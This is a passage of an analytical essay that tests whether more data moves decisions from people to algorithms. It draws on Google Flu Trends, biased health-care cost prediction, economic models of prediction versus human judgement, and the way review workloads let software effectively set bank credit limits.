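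Something similar may have happened with Google Flu Trends, which tracked flu through people's web searches. McAfee and Brynjolfsson praised it as a success because researchers had used it to predict surges in emergency room visits a week before official warnings. It later overestimated flu badly, and Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. The number of searches kept growing, but people search for flu for many reasons besides having it.

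### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

Even an excellent prediction improves a decision only if the predicted outcome matters to that decision. The textbook chapter uses "predictive optimization" to mean learning a decision rule from data by choosing an outcome to predict and basing decisions on the prediction. An admissions office using this method might predict applicants' college grades and admit those with the highest predictions. Officers who read whole applications can also consider a student's character, difficult circumstances or potential contribution to campus life. These factors affect the model's output only as far as they help to predict grades, and applicants who will take easy courses have an advantage.

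In the best-known example, studied by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, an American health system used an algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm predicted what each patient would cost, apparently on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, because of differences in how often people seek care and what care they receive. The algorithm therefore underestimated how much black patients would benefit. More billing records would have improved its cost predictions, but it would still have passed over the same patients.

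The chapter adds that the health system may have wanted to save money. Predicted cost would then have been the right target for its purpose, and critics should object to the purpose. The distinction is useful because a better target would fix a mismatch between target and purpose, but not a bad purpose.

Sometimes the target is close to the goal, but the decision depends on a different fact. Suppose a police force can patrol one of two districts. It correctly predicts that, without patrols, there will be 20 burglaries in the first district and 12 in the second. Patrols would make no difference in the first, where burglars work indoors in large apartment blocks, but would cut burglaries in the second from 12 to 4. A force that sends officers wherever it predicts the most burglaries will choose the first district and prevent no burglaries. Perfect predictions of burglaries without patrols would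 not help, because the force needs to know what a patrol would change. According to the chapter, it would need experiments to find out.

Premise 2 has some support. The chapter cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on how American housing authorities allocate assistance. The authorities' hand-written rules put veterans ahead of households that spend an especially large share of their income on rent, although helping those households seems closer to the purpose of the policy. The authorities rarely explained why. If they had to choose a target for a model to predict, they would at least have to say what they were trying to achieve. However, this moves the important decision to the person or committee that chooses the target.

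McAfee and Brynjolfsson also led a team that interviewed executives at 330 public companies. Companies in the top third of their industry for data-driven decision-making were on average 5% more productive and 6% more profitable than their competitors, even after the team accounted for labour, capital and ordinary spending on computers. This doesn't establish that the data caused the success, since well-run companies may be better both at using data and at everything else. The companies also rated themselves on how data-driven they were, and McAfee and Brynjolfsson report that executives often made a decision and then had their staff find numbers to support it. More importantly, the study looked at how much managers relied on data and did not compare managers with machines.

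### What better predictions leave for people to do

Even if predictions do improve decisions, people may become more important as a result. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives an economic model of when this happens. In the model, "judgement" means working out what each possible result would be worth, a narrower meaning than Arendt or Stader gives it.

Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment of 400 that has a 5% chance of being fraudulent. Approving it costs the bank 20 on average. If refusing a genuine payment only annoys the customer, at a cost of 10 to the bank, refusing costs 9.50 on average and the bank should refuse. If the customer is abroad and trying to pay a hospital, a wrong refusal might cost the bank 100, so refusing would cost 95 on average and the bank should approve. Finding out which situation applies takes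 time, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can do it.

Better prediction can make this work more or less valuable, depending on what people are looking for. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) distinguishes hidden opportunities, which make a risky option better than it looks, from hidden costs, which make it worse. Suppose a bank without a default model refuses every small business unless an officer finds a special reason to lend. With a model, it approves the safer half of 1,000 applicants. A tenth of the applicants have a hidden opportunity large enough to justify a loan, and another tenth have a hidden cost large enough to rule one out. Both groups are spread evenly across the safer and riskier halves.

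| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bank would refuse | 1,000 | 500 |
| Applicants the bank would approve | 0 | 500 |
| Hidden opportunities worth finding among the refusals | 100 | 50 |
| Hidden costs worth finding among the approvals | 0 | 50 |

The model halves the work for an officer who is good at spotting promising businesses. But without the model, an officer who is good at spotting trouble had nothing to do, because the bank was going to refuse everyone. With it, that officer can prevent 50 bad loans.

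Agrawal and colleagues apply the same reasoning to radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that it was no longer worth training radiologists. Better predictions from scans should let doctors avoid many invasive examinations and wait to see whether symptoms develop. The ability to recognise when waiting would be unusually bad for a particular patient then becomes more valuable, but Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether a radiologist or another doctor would make that judgement. Better prediction might therefore move a decision from one person to another without a machine ever making it.

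In their model, a decision moves to a machine when someone can work out in advance what to do in each situation. Self-driving cars became possible because machines learned to predict their surroundings and because it is fairly easy to describe what a car should do in given surroundings. For card payments, the bank's programmers know how to handle the most common situations, so they can write the responses into the software. They can also automate the strangest situations, because when nobody can tell what is going on, the bank will use a safe default, such as blocking the payment, and a program can do that as well as a person. People are most useful for situations in between, which are predictable but too uncommon for anyone to have worked out the answer beforehand.

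This result is surprising because people usually assume the hardest cases will stay with humans the longest. As predictions improve, more situations enter the middle group, and people have more to judge. But their judgements leave a record, which programmers can study and turn into new rules. The model doesn't show which effect is larger, so it leaves open whether better prediction will lead to more human decisions or fewer.

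Harari would reject the assumption that only people can work out what results are worth. If an algorithm can identify someone's feelings more accurately than she can, it could predict her values as well as the facts. This depends largely on how much her behaviour reveals about her values. Suppose a smoker buys a packet every day and wants to stop. A program with ten years of her purchase records will predict tomorrow's packet with near certainty, but that prediction would be a poor reason to order the packet for her. A language model might learn that she wants to quit by talking to her, so the assumption looks less safe for language models than for systems that only have purchase records. But she would have to tell it, and to do that she would first have to make up her mind about quitting.

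### Whether decisions go to the best decider

McAfee and Brynjolfsson present the third premise as advice, but it is often false as a description of what organisations do. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, yet they kept the right to do so. Judges in Virginia appeared to use their risk scores less over time. Green fears the opposite mistake, that agencies adopt faulty systems because an official's signature makes the systems look safe.

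Decisions may instead go to whatever people believe decides best. In an essay quoted in ArtsJournal's *In the Church of Big Data* (2016), Harari writes that religious myths once legitimised the authority of gods and humanist ideologies legitimised the authority of people, and that technologists are now creating a story that "legitimises the authority of algorithms and Big Data". If he is right, authority could move to algorithms that predict badly, as long as enough people accept the story. The conclusion of the data argument would then be true even though its premises were false.

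An organisation may also let a machine decide because people cost too much, even when they would decide better. In their 2018 presentation, Agrawal and colleagues consider what happens if people's judgement gets worse the more they have to oversee. Suppose a careful review takes 12 minutes, so an officer can manage 40 files in an eight-hour day. The bank receives 40 large applications and 200 small ones each day. Reviewing a large one improves the result by 50 on average, and reviewing a small one by 5. A single officer should therefore review the large ones and leave the small ones to the model. Reviewing the small ones too would add 1,000 a day, but the bank would need five more officers to do it. If an officer costs more than 200 a day, the bank will let the model settle every small loan.

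### The people in the data

The phrase "from people to machines" also leaves out the people who supplied the data. Esposito, a sociologist who draws on Luhmann, argues that recent algorithms succeeded because their designers stopped trying to reproduce human intelligence. In her view, the programs reproduce communication instead. They use what web users contribute, often without the users' knowledge, and provide information that nobody had in mind.

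Her argument suggests a different reading of Anderson's main example, Google's ranking, which he thought needed no knowledge of what made a page good. People who link to a page have usually looked at it and found some reason to mention it. The ranking works without a theory because it draws on millions of these judgements.

Another example is the online bookshops in McAfee and Brynjolfsson's article, whose recommendations improved each time a customer followed or ignored one. A bookseller who used to choose what to put in the window loses real authority to such a system. The customers don't gain that authority, because none of them intended to recommend anything to a stranger, but their choices affect what the next customer sees, much as 1,010 borrowers affected an applicant they had never met.

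Esposito's account fits systems like these better than it fits Samuel's checkers program, which learned much from games it played itself. She also wrote that algorithms playing Go or chess know nothing about the game. That is harder to maintain, at least for some models, because in experiments a model trained on Othello moves developed an internal representation of the board. Her point about where the data come from doesn't depend on her claim about Go and chess.

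### More cases than people can review

A better argument that more data moves decisions to machines relies on the quantity of data rather than its effect on accuracy. Carroll (2008), in *What Good is a Theory?*, a physicist's reply to Anderson, mentions the Large Hadron Collider, which was about to start operating. Its detectors would produce 10 petabytes of data a second, and physicists planned to store about 15 petabytes a year. The detectors would therefore produce as much data in a second and a half as physicists planned to store in a year. An automatic trigger has to select which collisions to keep, and physicists never see the rest.

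The trigger selects collisions because it is fast enough to do so, and no number of physicists could be. It doesn't have to select better than a physicist would. Physicists gave it this task openly, and they can check it by also keeping a small random sample of collisions. In an ordinary organisation, a machine can take over a task because people are too slow for it without anyone announcing the change.

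Suppose a bank used to review a customer's credit limit only when the customer asked, which happened 2,000 times a year. It then starts receiving live data on everyone's spending, and its software proposes a new limit for each of its 100,000 customers every night. Reviewing every proposal for ten minutes would take more than 2,000 officers working eight hours a day, and the bank has two. Its policy still requires an officer to approve every change, so each morning they approve the whole list. The officers have the same formal authority as before, but the software now determines nearly every limit. This would happen even if the software's proposals were slightly worse than the officers' own.

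This version requires only that the number of cases grows faster than the time people have to examine them, and that the organisation goes ahead anyway. Going ahead is a choice, because the bank could instead change no more than 96 limits a day, which is as many as its two officers have time to check. So although nobody gave the software authority over credit limits, somebody decided to adjust 100,000 of them every night, and a regulator who thinks this is too many can tell the bank to adjust fewer.

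More data moves decisions to machines mainly by letting organisations make decisions they previously didn't make, or make them far more often. A bank that collects ten times as many facts about the same 20 applicants a month still has enough officers to handle them. Decisions can also move to machines for reasons other than data. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined as AI tools produced more code, regardless of any change in the company's data.

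This explanation is hard to test when the machines improve as the workload grows, since people might check less because they are overwhelmed or because they have good reason to trust the output. A bank could separate the two causes if a competitor closed and the bank's applications doubled overnight while its model stayed the same. If the bank regularly plants 40 files with known mistakes and its officers caught 30 of them before the closure, a drop to 15 afterwards would mean that overload had moved real authority to the model. If the officers still caught 30, they would have coped with the extra work, and this version of the argument would fail at that bank.

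The opposite test would keep the workload constant and give a random half of the officers a more accurate model. If only those officers then examined fewer files, the original argument would gain some support, because better predictions would have led them to leave more decisions to the model. The bank would also have to check whether managers had told anyone to review less, since the managers would then have given the model that authority themselves.
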